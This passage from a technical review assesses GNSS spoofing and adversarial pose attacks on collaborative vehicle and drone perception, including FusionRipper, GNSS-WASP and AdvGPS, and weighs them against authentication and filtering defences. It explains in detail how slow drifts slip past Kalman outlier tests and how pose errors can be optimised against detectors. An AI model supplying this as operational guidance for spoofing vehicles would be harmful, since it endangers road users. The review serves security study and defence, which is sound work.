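When the attacker spoofs only the collaborator, the full 3 m error enters the relative pose. Shifting only the ego vehicle 3 m to the east would put the hidden car in the same wrong place. Spoofing only one of two nearby vehicles may be hard because radio signals spread. It could still happen if only one vehicle is within the transmitter's range, if a building shields one of them, or if only one vehicle's receiver or localisation software rejects the false signals.

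False signals that give both vehicles the same position misplace the collaborator's data by the true distance between them, which is 60 m here. The ego vehicle can easily detect this error because two vehicles cannot occupy the same spot. For two outdoor robots working 2 m apart, the error would be only 2 m, which is much less conspicuous but still large enough to ruin the fusion.

A common shift cancels out of the relative pose, so the two vehicles still agree about where the hidden car is. But they no longer agree with anything located without the false signals. On a map, a 3 m shift could put both vehicles in the next lane. If a roadside unit with a surveyed position also saw the hidden car, the ego vehicle would place the unit's detection 13 m to the right and the collaborator's detection 10 m to the right.

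Comparisons within the group cannot reveal such a shift. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (Park and Yoo, 2026) describes this as a symmetry. Adding the same offset to every reported position leaves all differences and distances unchanged, so any test that uses only those quantities gives the same result as before. In the paper's simulations, a published detector of this kind flagged a slow common drift in 1.7% of cases, below its set false-alarm rate of 5%. One independent reference position is enough to make a common shift observable, and at least two are needed to recover a shift that includes a rotation.

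### Moving a group while almost keeping its formation

An exact common shift would need transmitters as far away as satellites, but an approximate one may be enough. *GNSS-WASP* (Tibaldo, Sathaye et al., 2025) describes an attack designed to move every receiver in an area by roughly the same offset without tracking any of them. It uses a separate, synchronised transmitter for each imitated satellite, so the false signals arrive from different directions and their relative delays change from place to place much as the genuine ones do. The match is exact at one reference point and worsens with distance from it.

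The researchers tested the attack on commercial receivers. They sent the false signals through cables because broadcasting them would be illegal and could cause harm, and they used software to simulate the path from each transmitter to each receiver. For the main group test, they placed four receivers on a roof at known distances from each other and recorded genuine signals overnight. They then fed each receiver false signals for four scenarios, with the group 10, 250, 500 or 1,000 m from the reference point, and recorded five minutes of positions for each scenario.

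Their main result is an average error of 0.97 m in the distance between two receivers about 10 m apart, at 1,000 m from the reference point. Their measurements for all six pairs vary more. The table gives the average measured distance for two of the pairs. The last row, calculated from their results, shows how far the average distance was from the true distance, averaged over all six pairs.

| | No spoofing | 10 m from reference | 250 m | 500 m | 1,000 m |
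|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 11.02 m apart | 11.23 m | 11.43 m | 11.19 m | 10.64 m | 11.67 m |
| Pair 21.53 m apart | 21.32 m | 15.94 m | 21.55 m | 18.01 m | 25.63 m |
| Average error, six pairs | 0.2 m | 2.4 m | 0.6 m | 2.0 m | 1.9 m |

In theory the error should be smallest near the reference point, but it was largest in the 10 m scenario. Imperfect synchronisation between the transmitters is a plausible reason. In a separate comparison, Tibaldo and colleagues found an average position error of 2.1 m with well-synchronised transmitters and 49 m with poorly synchronised ones. Warm weather disturbed the transmitters' clocks even in the cable tests, and wind would make an outdoor attack with flying transmitters harder still.

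Even so, the results undermine a common defence. Several proposed detectors place receivers at known distances from one another and raise an alarm if their computed positions collapse to one point, which does not happen under this attack. A single distance reading would also rarely reveal an average error of 2 m, because readings varied by 4 to 9 m either way (three standard deviations) even without spoofing.

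Tibaldo and colleagues also simulated a defender with four receivers at the corners of a 100 m square, a spacing that only a large ship or a formation of vehicles could achieve. They set the detector to raise a false alarm at most about once in 500 readings. The attack still went undetected across an area of about 0.25 km² with low receiver noise and more than 1 km² with higher noise. Combining readings over one second made detection more likely, and keeping a running sum of the errors worked even better. Both methods take time, and the error does not always accumulate, because it changes as the satellites move.

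Even if spoofing roughly preserves the formation, the remaining relative error may still corrupt the fused picture in collaborative perception. An extra relative error of 2 m in any horizontal direction would push a car's box below an IoU of 0.5. Vehicles are also often farther apart than the receivers in this test, and the attack's geometry makes errors differ more between distant points. Group spoofing could therefore pass a coarse distance check and still misalign shared data.

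Park and Yoo (2026), in *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax*, found that the attack leaves a trace in the raw pseudoranges. A satellite is so far away that its signal reaches a group of drones as an almost flat wave, while the wave from a nearer transmitter is noticeably curved. In their scenario, the curvature changed the pseudoranges by 20 to 40 cm across a swarm 90 m wide. The attacker cannot remove this effect by adjusting the transmission time, because that changes the delay equally for every drone.

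They simulated 16 drones and searched for the curvature in 10-second windows. Their test detected the attack in 13–60% of windows during straight flight, and in all windows during a turn if the receivers measured speed very precisely. Tibaldo and colleagues' detector detected it in at most 5% of windows. Detection would be harder for cars in a city, because reflections from buildings can change pseudoranges by several metres, which could mask a 20 cm signal. The simulation included only receiver noise. The curvature also shrinks with the square of the group's width, so it is much smaller for small groups.

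### False headings and false time

GNSS supplies position, velocity and time directly but heading only indirectly, so an attacker who spoofs satellite signals has less control over orientation than a dishonest collaborator does.

Some vehicles estimate their heading from their direction of travel, and a false sideways drift can corrupt this estimate. If a car drives at 10 m/s and its computed position drifts sideways at 0.2 m/s, its apparent direction changes by 1.1°, enough to shift the computed position of an object 50 m away by 1 m. A car that also measures its rotation with inertial sensors may detect the conflict. If a single transmitter captures two vehicles, both also compute the same false direction of travel. The vehicles in the street scene face opposite ways, so at least one heading would be badly wrong if they relied on GNSS alone.

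Other vehicles compute their heading by comparing the signals at two antennas a known distance apart. False signals from a single transmitter give both antennas the same computed position, so the heading calculation is likely to fail. That failure is easier to notice than a plausible wrong heading.

Agents also use satellite time to label their sensor data. If a collaborator's clock is 100 milliseconds slow, its data look 100 milliseconds older than they are, and an ego vehicle that corrects for delay will move each moving object too far along its path. A car travelling at 50 km/h ends up 1.4 m too far ahead. Without this correction, the ego vehicle may combine frames from different moments. A time error can misplace moving objects while leaving parked cars in the right place, whereas the position errors in the previous section shift everything a collaborator sees.

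If all agents have the same false time, the error cancels out between them. The clock differences that a single transmitter causes as a side effect are also harmless, because a car at 50 km/h moves less than a hundredth of a millimetre in 200 nanoseconds. A harmful time error has to be far larger, such as the delay from a replay. An error of several seconds would be easier to catch, since messages would seem out of date or appear to come from the future.

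### Spoofing in the field

Shipping is the closest real counterpart to a spoofed collaborator. Ships broadcast their GNSS positions to each other through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), so a spoofed ship unintentionally sends a false position to everyone nearby. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock et al., 2026) analysed AIS data from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. The study looked for physically impossible movements reported by many ships in an area at the same time. It found 31 persistent trouble spots, at least 22 of them with strong evidence of spoofing, in patterns that matched regional conflicts and economic sanctions.

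The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near Jeddah in the Red Sea in May 2025. The Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation (RNTF), which campaigns for backups to GPS, lists the grounding in *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026) among accidents that people have attributed to spoofing. The ship study covers only the months before the grounding, so it shows that the area had a spoofing problem but cannot establish what caused the accident.

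Aircraft face the same problem. Inside GNSS's *Galileo Leads the Way in GNSS Spoofing Protection with OSNMA* describes daily position errors of hundreds of kilometres, particularly around the Baltic Sea, the Black Sea and parts of the Middle East. Errors of this size are dangerous for navigation, but a fusion system could easily reject a collaborator whose reported position was hundreds of kilometres away.

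In October 2026, it came to light that thieves had stolen more than $100 million of data-centre freight in the United States since June, according to RNTF's *Highway thieves are spoofing GPS to steal millions in data center-bound cargo* (2026), which reproduces an Ars Technica report on an NBC News investigation. In one of the largest thefts, they spoofed tracking coordinates to prevent digital monitoring. The report does not specify whether they used false radio signals or altered the tracking data directly.

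None of these cases targeted collaborative perception. Few vehicles on public roads exchange sensor data, according to Boban and colleagues, so there has been little to attack. The incidents show that people spoof satellite positions over wide areas and for profit, but not that anyone can hold a moving car's reported pose at a harmful error of one or two metres.

### Signal authentication

Galileo's free authentication service, OSNMA, became operational on 24 July 2025. Satellites add a digital signature to their orbit and time data, and a suitable receiver uses public keys to check that the data came from Galileo unchanged. All newly registered EU trucks and buses have needed a tachograph (a device that records driving times) with OSNMA since December 2025, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). That requirement does not cover the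 receivers that automated vehicles use for localisation.

ESA's *Galileo vs. spoofing* (2026) reports outdoor trials at Jammertest, an annual event in Norway where organisers broadcast real interference. Receivers with OSNMA, Galileo's service for authenticating navigation messages, could tell genuine messages from modified ones. But the European GNSS Service Centre acknowledges that OSNMA "does not prevent spoofing".

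OSNMA's signature authenticates the content of a message, but a receiver computes its position from the message's arrival time. An attacker who relays a genuine signal with a small extra delay changes the pseudorange and leaves the signature valid. EUSPA points out that unpredictable bits in the signal make this harder, but Tibaldo and colleagues cite a 2023 demonstration that bypassed OSNMA by selectively delaying signals. They expect that a relay version of their own group attack could do the same.

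A planned Galileo Signal Authentication Service will authenticate the ranging signal itself, which addresses this weakness more directly. Its published design allows one check every 30 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels more than 400 m in that time, so the service could confirm that a receiver is using genuine signals but could not verify every frame of shared sensor data.

Civilian GPS is further behind. *DOT Liaisons to the GPS Enterprise* (Hansen and Skalski, April 2026) describes the US Department of Transportation's task as developing requirements and an implementation strategy for signal authentication. One route it outlines would authenticate both data and ranging within the newer civilian signals, and the other would use a separate channel to authenticate the data of existing signals. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's page *NAVIGATION TECHNOLOGY SATELLITE* describes an experimental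 satellite, NTS-3, that is to test Chimera, a protocol designed to authenticate orbit data and range measurements together. NTS-3 has been in orbit since August 2025, but it does not provide a service that vehicles can use.

### Directional antennas

An antenna array can distinguish signals by direction. Controlled reception pattern antennas (CRPAs) are arrays that adjust how they combine the signals from several small antennas, which strengthens reception towards the satellites and suppresses it towards a source of interference. They work particularly well against an attack from a single transmitter. Genuine satellites are spread across the sky, so a full set of satellite signals from one direction is a clear sign of spoofing, and the array can suppress reception from that direction.

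Cost, size and export rules have kept these antennas mostly in military use. Hansen and Skalski report that the United States has removed CRPA technology from its Munitions List, which controls exports of military equipment. They call the change a "fast-lane" to more resilient civilian positioning and say that ready-made products already suit some users.

The protection weakens against several transmitters. A four-element array can fully suppress signals from at most three directions, and a seven-element array from at most six. In the attack by Tibaldo and colleagues, each false signal also arrives from roughly the direction of the satellite it imitates, so suppressing it would suppress the genuine signal too.

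## Does onboard localisation stop a spoofed position?

Onboard localisation stops most false positions that jump or clearly conflict with other sensors, but a slow drift can get through when those sensors are uncertain. In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) tested a production system for automated cars. In 76% of ten-second periods, the most effective false positions they found moved its estimate sideways by less than 0.9 m. But when an attack could last two minutes, it reached that error from at least 97% of starting points on local roads. These tests fed false positions directly into the software. No published experiment appears to have traced false radio signals through a full localisation system and into collaborative detection.

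### How a filter combines sensors

Most localisation software of this type uses a Kalman filter, including 14 of the 18 designs that Shen and colleagues found at leading robotics conferences in 2018 and 2019. The filter keeps estimates of the vehicle's position, velocity and orientation, each with a variance that measures its uncertainty.

The filter repeats two steps. It first predicts the vehicle's new position from inertial measurements and increases the variance, because every prediction adds some error. When a position arrives from GNSS or from matching LiDAR scans to a map, the filter moves its estimate part of the way towards that measurement. For a single coordinate, such as sideways position, the update is:

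K = P / (P + R)

new estimate = x + K (z − x)

new variance = (1 − K) P

Here x is the predicted position and P its variance, and z is the measurement and R its stated variance. The gain K lies between 0 and 1 and is large when the prediction is uncertain or the measurement's stated variance is small.

Before updating, the filter checks whether the measurement is an outlier. A common check, the chi-squared test, computes (z − x)² / (P + R) and discards or down-weights the measurement if the result exceeds 3.841. If the variances are correct, about 5% of genuine measurements fail.

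Suppose a car drives straight and its filter predicts its sideways position exactly. The prediction has a variance of 0.01 m² (a standard deviation of 0.1 m) and the GNSS position has a variance of 0.04 m² (0.2 m), so K is 0.2. The filter discards a false position 3 m to the side, which gives a test value of 180, but accepts one 0.4 m to the side, which gives 3.2. The table shows what happens if the bias stays at 0.4 m and the car's motion restores the variance to 0.01 m² before each update.

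| False position number | Residual (z − x) | Test value | Error in the estimate after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 m | 3.20 | 0.08 m |
| 2 | 0.32 m | 2.05 | 0.14 m |
| 3 | 0.26 m | 1.31 | 0.20 m |
| 10 | 0.05 m | 0.06 | 0.36 m |

The test value falls as the estimate approaches the false position, so the bias becomes harder to detect the longer it lasts. The false position doesn't affect the stated variance, because the variance formula doesn't use the measured values. After ten updates the filter still reports a standard deviation of 0.09 m, although its estimate is wrong by 0.36 m. A collaborator could send that standard deviation with its pose, and the ego vehicle would see no sign of a problem.

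A constant bias can shift the estimate by at most its own size, but a drifting bias can keep pushing it further. If the false position stays 0.4 m ahead of the estimate, each update adds 0.08 m to the error. After nine updates, the error exceeds 0.67 m, the largest sideways offset at which a car's bounding box still meets an IoU threshold of 0.5.

Map matching normally prevents this by pulling the estimate back toward the correct position. Suppose five correct LiDAR positions arrive after the first false one, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. If we ignore the uncertainty that motion adds between them, they reduce the 0.08 m error to 0.016 m. If their stated standard deviation is 0.5 m, the filter gives them little weight and 0.069 m remains. If the estimate gets about 1 m away from the LiDAR position, the filter's outlier test discards the correct LiDAR position instead of the false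 one.

Software can also look for small, persistent residuals with a cumulative-sum test, which adds them up over many measurements and raises an alarm when the total is too large. But Wang, Hong and Ban (2022) point out in *Infrastructure-enabled GPS Spoofing Detection and Correction* that the prediction itself may already be wrong. The residuals then understate the error. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) cites an inertial monitor that accumulates small discrepancies and can detect centimetre-level drift within a minute. That might be too slow for some of the attacks below, although a faster drift should also produce larger discrepancies.

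### FusionRipper

Shen and colleagues studied the localisation module of Baidu Apollo, an automated-driving platform already used for taxi services in China. The module combines GNSS, inertial sensors and LiDAR map matching, and its developers reported an average error of 5.4 cm. Baidu supplied the module only as compiled software, so the researchers tested it by changing its inputs and observing its outputs.

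They first tested how far an attacker could move the position estimate in ten seconds, trying many false positions at each GNSS update of a four-minute recording from a real car. Most attempts had little effect, because the first false position could move the estimate by at most about 6 cm without failing the outlier test, and five LiDAR positions then corrected the estimate before the next GNSS update. With artificial data without sensor noise, the largest deviation was 7.6 cm.

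In 14% of the periods from the real recording, however, the deviation exceeded 2 m and grew exponentially. The filter had begun to discard LiDAR positions as outliers, so its estimate followed the false GNSS position. Shen and colleagues call this a take-over effect. It was most strongly linked to high uncertainty in the filter's estimate and high reported uncertainty in the LiDAR position. Ordinary sensor noise and imperfect map matching cause both, so these conditions come and go as the car drives.

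An attacker can't see these variances, so FusionRipper, the attack Shen and colleagues designed, starts with a small constant offset and waits until the car visibly drifts in its lane. It then increases the offset rapidly. On the Apollo recording, the two stages together reached the off-road target from 98% of starting points, compared with 14% for the first stage alone and 10% for the second alone.

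An attack counted as a success if it moved the filter's estimate far enough sideways to drive the car off the road or into the oncoming lane. Those distances were 0.895 m and 2.405 m on local roads, and 1.945 m and 2.855 m on highways. The researchers started an attack at every GNSS update in six recordings and calculated the share of attacks that succeeded within two minutes.

The lowest success rates on any recording were 97% for the off-road target and 91.3% for the wrong-way target, and successful attacks took less than 30 seconds on average. These figures use the attack settings that worked best on each recording, which a real attacker would not know in advance. With settings chosen on other recordings from the same vehicle, the average success rates were 84.2% and 80.7%, respectively.

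Only the Apollo recording included the map needed for real LiDAR matching. For the other five, the researchers substituted the car's true position and assigned it a typical uncertainty. They argue that this made the attack harder, since real map matching is sometimes less certain. But it also means that most of the evidence doesn't show how a real LiDAR localiser behaves under attack.

Less accurate localisation was much easier to spoof. Random false positions reached the off-road target in 3.7% of attempts against Apollo's module, but in more than 95% against two general robotics filters, which already had errors of 1–2 m without an attack. A cheap robot with a Kalman filter may therefore have far less protection than the Apollo results suggest.

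Shen and colleagues also let the car's steering respond to the false estimate. In calculations based on the Apollo recording, the attack's success rate fell only slightly, to 97.0% and 93.9%. In two simulated driving scenarios, a car running the complete Apollo system hit a road barrier or a traffic sign. Shen and colleagues did not attack a real vehicle or transmit any signals. They assumed that an attacker could set the receiver's position accurately and with a normal-looking uncertainty.

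### How a vehicle's motion affects the attack

Shen and colleagues found no significant link between inertial measurements and take-over. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues challenged that result in *The Ghost Navigator* (2025). They observed a take-over in 16.7% of attempts when a car turned and accelerated at the same time, even with little change in sensor noise.

*The Ghost Navigator* tested a purpose-built filter on simulated data without sensor noise, so that only the motion changed. As acceleration increased, the filter gave more weight to the GNSS position. A fixed false offset moved the estimate about 16% further than expected at an acceleration of 2 m/s², and up to 31% further when the simulated car turned sharply at higher speed. Turning at a steady, low speed made little difference. Its project page adds that the filter gave GNSS less weight when the vehicle was stationary or slowing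 down.

The effect depends partly on which measurements the filter uses. When Zhang, Cheng and colleagues removed GNSS velocity from their filter, the extra deviation was the same at every acceleration. They also compared their model with Apollo's module, using real recordings at 0.5–4.5 m/s. Deviations increased only modestly with speed, with all averages between about 4.6 and 5.2 m.

Based on this pattern, their attack starts when the car is accelerating or cruising, instead of waiting for the car to drift in its lane. They compared the attack with FusionRipper on one Apollo dataset, adding large errors to the false positions to imitate an imperfect attacker. The times are averages with standard deviations.

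| Attack | Off-road success | Off-road time | Wrong-way success | Wrong-way time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FusionRipper | 59.5% | 20.2 ± 12.3 s | 45.5% | 24.5 ± 13.2 s |
| The Ghost Navigator | 82.0% | 16.6 ± 3.6 s | 73.5% | 21.8 ± 2.9 s |

The more consistent timing may matter more than the small reduction in average time, because some FusionRipper attacks took nearly 80 seconds. But the comparison covers only three acceleration phases and three cruising phases. In separate tests, the new attack succeeded in 85–100% of attempts. The researchers had searched for the best starting point and repeated the attack there, so these rates apply to favourable moments, not an average drive.

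They also tested a real automated vehicle running Apollo on a closed road at 1–4 m/s (about 4–14 km/h). False positions made it steer into roadside obstacles, although the paper gives no success rate for these runs. This is stronger evidence than a simulation because the vehicle's own sensors and steering responded to the attack, but the false GNSS data entered through software, not by radio.

### Drones

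Many drones have less to check GNSS against. The filter in ArduPilot, a widely used open-source autopilot, combines GPS with accelerometers, gyroscopes, magnetometers and barometers, according to *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025). A barometer measures height and a magnetometer helps with heading, but neither measures horizontal position. Inertial sensors can expose a sudden jump in position, but their error grows over time, so they can miss a spoofed position that drifts slowly.

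In *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs*, Sathaye, Strohmeier and colleagues (2022) attacked popular commercial drones from DJI and Autel with real radio signals in a controlled chamber. The drones were vulnerable, but steering one without crashing it required careful changes to the false signals in real time. Producing a wrong position was therefore much easier than controlling the drone's flight. An attacker who only wants to misplace a drone's shared sensor data may not need full control, though the study did not test that.

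More recent work tends to examine either the filter or the radio signal. In a simulation of PX4, another open-source autopilot, *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025) moved the position estimate away from the drone's true position while keeping the test ratio below 1, the limit above which PX4 rejects a measurement as an outlier. In a mathematical analysis, *Black-box Stealthy GPS Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2024) describes how a slower drift is harder to detect but takes longer to have an effect.

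*QUADFormer* (2024) tested a learned attack detector by broadcasting real spoofing signals outdoors to a PX4 drone that also carried a stereo camera and inertial sensors. The detector needed about one second to produce a result, and the drone used the false position during that time. This delay was acceptable in the test flights, but a drone that shares ten frames a second would send about ten with a wrong pose before the detector responded.

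### From a wrong estimate to a wrong shared pose

The localisation attacks produce errors large enough to harm collaborative detection. FusionRipper's smallest target, 0.895 m, is beyond the 0.67 m sideways limit. In the ten-second analysis of the Apollo recording, the best possible attack reached 0.5 m in 29% of periods and 0.895 m in 24%, so between 24% and 29% of periods allowed an error of 0.67 m. An attacker who wanted only to corrupt shared data would gain few extra opportunities by aiming for 0.67 m instead of 0.895 m, at least in that recording.

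Unlike the random noise in most perception tests, these errors grow over time and stay on the same side from one frame to the next, so averaging several frames would not remove them. An error that takes 20–30 seconds to reach 0.9 m grows by an average of 3–5 cm a second, with much of the growth near the end. In the AdvGPS study, Li and colleagues did not check whether a localisation filter would produce the poses they tested. FusionRipper's results cover only sideways position, so they don't show how much an attacker could change heading, height or position along the road.

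An automated car can make the false pose look normal by steering to correct it. If its position estimate drifts 0.9 m to the right, the car steers left until the estimate is back in the centre of the lane. The car is now 0.9 m left of centre, but it reports its position as the centre. The ego vehicle would then place everything the car detects 0.9 m too far to the right. With a human driver, the car would stay in its lane while its reported position drifted, and the driver might not notice.

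Cameras that detect lane markings could reveal the automated car's real position. Shen and colleagues suggested this as a safeguard, and *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023) develops the idea. However, lane markings give little information about position along the road, and errors in that direction can also cause missed detections.

Timing would also make the attack harder. Two cars approaching each other at 50 km/h close a gap of 100 m in 3.6 seconds, while the attacks took about 17–30 seconds on average. The attacker would have to corrupt the collaborator's pose before the two cars came within useful range and keep it wrong until they met. The attacker would have more time if the target stayed near the ego vehicle, for example by driving ahead of it in the same direction.

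Some vehicles may share a position that never passes through the localisation filter. In *GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications*, Jiménez, Arquero-Gallego and colleagues (2026) used real radio signals to attack a commercial vehicle communication unit. The unit has its own GNSS receiver, which it uses to generate the messages that tell other road users where the vehicle is. The false signals imitated cars moving at 90, 145 and 200 km/h, and the researchers report that the attack degraded the service undetected. If a vehicle attached this unit's position to its sensor data, its onboard filter would offer no protection, however good it was.

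The experiments cover different parts of the path from radio signal to fused picture:

| Study | How the false position entered | Localisation under test | Result measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiménez and colleagues | Radio signals | GNSS receiver in a communication unit | Vehicle position messages |
| Sathaye and colleagues | Radio signals in a chamber | Commercial drones' own systems | Control of the drone |
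| Shen and colleagues | Altered data in recordings and simulation | GNSS, inertial sensors and LiDAR | Sideways error and simulated crashes |
| Zhang, Cheng and colleagues | Altered data in recordings and a real vehicle | GNSS, inertial sensors and LiDAR | Sideways error and real collisions |
| Li and colleagues (AdvGPS) | Altered pose numbers | None | Collaborative detection |

No study in the table covers the whole path, and broader reviews don't either. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 121 papers on sensor attacks and stressed that an error matters only if it survives sensor fusion and the software that follows. It considered single vehicles and left out network attacks on connected ones.

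Multiplying the separate results would not give a reliable estimate of the overall risk, because FusionRipper's success rates assume that the radio attack has already worked, and the detection losses in perception studies come from pose errors with a different size and pattern. A useful next experiment would be to record the pose errors from a localisation attack and apply them to a collaborative driving dataset. This would show how detectors respond to realistic drift without an illegal broadcast, but the radio step would still need testing in a shielded chamber or at an authorised site.

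## How can an attacker choose the most harmful small error?

An attacker can compute how a small change in a pose would affect a detector, then keep changing the pose in the direction that does more damage. AdvGPS, by Li and colleagues, appears to be the first study to apply this method to poses in collaborative perception. With errors of at most 1.118 m along each horizontal axis and 1.395 m in height, it lowered the AP of five fusion models from about 0.9 to between 0.30 and 0.50, below the 0.557 that a single vehicle scored. However, random errors within the same limits caused about two-thirds as much loss, and the study's results suggest that its search did not find the worst errors.

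### Searching with gradients

For each input of a neural network, software can calculate how quickly a chosen score would rise if that input increased slightly. Together, these rates of change form the gradient. Training uses gradients to adjust a network's internal weights and reduce its errors. An adversarial attack changes the input to increase the network's errors, without changing the weights.

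When the input is a pose, the calculation runs backwards through the whole fusion process, from the final boxes to the six pose numbers. It shows, for example, how a slightly larger x would change the final score.

AdvGPS uses only the sign of each rate:

new error = old error + α × sign(gradient)

Here α is a fixed step size. Suppose the score rises slowly as x increases and falls steeply as y increases. The attack adds α to x and subtracts α from y, even though y affects the score much more. If an error would exceed its limit, the attack keeps it at the limit. The gradient changes as the pose moves, so AdvGPS recalculates it and repeats the step ten times.

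In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the target model's internals and can calculate its gradients directly. A black-box attacker has to run the search on a substitute model and hope that the resulting error also harms the target.

In *Fooling LiDAR Perception via Adversarial Trajectory Perturbation*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2021) described FLAT, an earlier attack that used the same approach against a single vehicle. A car moves while its LiDAR completes a sweep (1.5 m in a twentieth of a second at 30 m/s), so software uses the car's estimated trajectory to correct the points. FLAT adds errors to that trajectory. The researchers studied small errors because they expected the car's other sensors to expose metre-scale ones.

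With position errors of up to 10 cm, FLAT lowered a detector's AP for the easiest cars from 0.474 to 0.117 at an IoU threshold of 0.7. Random errors with a standard deviation of 10 cm lowered it to 0.170. AdvGPS allows errors more than ten times as large as FLAT's. It also moves each collaborator's point cloud as a rigid block, whereas FLAT could distort the cloud by giving different parts of a sweep different errors.

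### The three parts of the objective

AdvGPS adds three scores with equal weight and searches for the pose error that makes the total as large as possible:

total = D_app + D_dist + D_task

D_app, the "appearance" score, measures how far the collaborator's points have moved. It is the mean squared error between the point cloud placed with the true pose and the same cloud placed with the false one. If the error is a pure shift of (a, b, c) metres, every point moves by the same amount, so apart from a constant factor

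D_app = a² + b² + c²

This score depends only on the size of the shift, not on its direction or what the scene contains. Maximizing it drives the error towards its limits but doesn't identify which direction harms detection most. Its gradient is also zero at zero error, so a search that uses D_app alone needs a non-zero starting error, which determines the direction. The paper specifies neither the starting error nor the step size.

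D_dist compares the features that the encoder (the part of the network that turns points into a feature map) produces with true and false poses. It uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a standard measure of the difference between two sets of samples. In its usual form,

MMD² = average k(u, u′) + average k(v, v′) − 2 × average k(u, v)

Here u and u′ come from the original features, v and v′ come from the altered ones, and the function k measures similarity. If the two sets have the same distribution, the three averages cancel. If features resemble others in their own set more than those in the other set, the result is positive. A large value means the fusion network receives features with an unfamiliar overall pattern, even if no single feature looks extreme.

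D_task is the detection loss, which detectors are trained to minimise. It combines errors in recognising objects with errors in the position and shape of their boxes, so it is the only score that directly measures harm to detection. AdvGPS needs the true boxes for every frame to calculate it.

### Limits and test design

Li and colleagues limit the attacker's errors to the average errors they cite from Chiang, Tsai and colleagues (2020), *Performance Enhancement of INS/GNSS/Refreshed-SLAM Integration for Acceptable Lane-Level Navigation Accuracy*: 1.118 m horizontally, 1.395 m in height and 0.141° in heading. They apply the horizontal limit to x and y separately, so an attack that reaches both limits moves a vehicle 1.58 m horizontally, 41% more than the average it is meant to imitate. The total shift can reach 2.11 m when height is included.

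They apply the heading limit to all three angles. For an object 100 m from the collaborator, a rotation of 0.141° shifts its position by only 0.25 m, so the position limits allow far more movement than the angle limits do.

The tests used 594 frames from OPV2V's simulated Culver City, with one to five connected vehicles in range. The five target models were AttFuse, F-Cooper, V2X-ViT, CoBEVT and V2VAM, an attention-based model developed by some of the same researchers. All five are intermediate-fusion methods and used the PointPillars encoder, which sorts LiDAR points into vertical columns.

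For the black-box test, Li and colleagues built a substitute model with a different encoder (VoxelNet) and a different fusion method (a simple attention-based network) from the targets, although it performed the same task on the same scenes. They used this substitute to calculate false poses for the nearby vehicles, then applied the same poses to all five targets.

### Results compared with random errors

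The next table gives AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 when the attacker changes x, y and z. The random errors are uniformly distributed within the same limits. The last two columns, calculated from the paper's results, split the total drop in AP into the part that random errors also cause and the further drop under AdvGPS.

| Fusion model | No attack | Random errors | AdvGPS | Loss with random errors | Further loss with AdvGPS |
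|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttFuse | 0.918 | 0.657 | 0.502 | 0.261 | 0.155 |
| F-Cooper | 0.898 | 0.526 | 0.299 | 0.372 | 0.227 |
| V2VAM | 0.920 | 0.568 | 0.422 | 0.352 | 0.146 |
| V2X-ViT | 0.928 | 0.589 | 0.433 | 0.339 | 0.156 |
| CoBEVT | 0.904 | 0.570 | 0.397 | 0.334 | 0.173 |

All five models scored below the single-vehicle baseline of 0.557 under AdvGPS. But random errors alone removed most of the benefit of collaboration. They pushed F-Cooper below the baseline and left V2VAM, V2X-ViT and CoBEVT at most 0.032 above it. Random errors account for 62–71% of the total loss, depending on the model.

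The losses from random errors are unusually large for V2X-ViT, a model designed to tolerate some pose error. In *Self-Localized Collaborative Perception*, Ni, Lei and colleagues (2024) also tested V2X-ViT on OPV2V. With normally distributed noise of 1.5 m and 1.5°, its AP at the same threshold fell from 0.946 to 0.796, a loss of 0.150 compared with 0.339 in the table. The tests differ in several ways. For example, Ni and colleagues left height unchanged, and their single-vehicle detector scored 0.786, so their test was easier without collaborators. Training may matter too, but the AdvGPS paper does not report whether its target models were trained with noisy poses.

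### How much does optimisation add?

The extra loss under AdvGPS may come partly from larger errors, not only from optimisation. A random error drawn uniformly from −1.118 m to +1.118 m averages only 0.56 m in absolute size on each axis, while an optimised error can stay at the limit on all three axes.

Li and colleagues tested a fixed offset at the maximum on every axis: 1.118 m in x, 1.118 m in y and 1.395 m in z. AttFuse scored 0.651 with this offset, almost the same as with random errors (0.657) and well above its score under AdvGPS (0.502). They concluded that gradient-based optimisation does more harm than an attack without gradients. The result shows at least that the size of the error alone cannot explain the difference on AttFuse.

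This control doesn't separate the effect of optimising the offsets from the effect of varying them, though. The paper describes one offset, apparently used for every vehicle and frame. A shared offset leaves the collaborators' data aligned with each other, whereas AdvGPS can shift each collaborator differently. A better control would give every vehicle the maximum offset but choose the signs at random. Li and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers could run that test.

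The paper's other attacks give further reason to doubt that the gradient finds especially harmful directions. Three are standard methods. FGSM takes one signed-gradient step, I-FGSM takes several smaller ones, and PGD takes several and returns the error to its permitted range whenever it goes outside. The fourth, which the paper calls a position-altering attack, also uses gradients and has the same limits. The table shows AP when each attack uses the substitute model to change x, y and z.

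| Fusion model | Random errors | FGSM | I-FGSM | PGD | Position-altering | AdvGPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttFuse | 0.657 | 0.583 | 0.638 | 0.612 | 0.561 | 0.502 |
| F-Cooper | 0.526 | 0.550 | 0.601 | 0.583 | 0.527 | 0.299 |
| V2VAM | 0.568 | 0.593 | 0.653 | 0.628 | 0.563 | 0.422 |
| V2X-ViT | 0.589 | 0.615 | 0.671 | 0.644 | 0.533 | 0.433 |
| CoBEVT | 0.570 | 0.592 | 0.649 | 0.624 | 0.559 | 0.397 |

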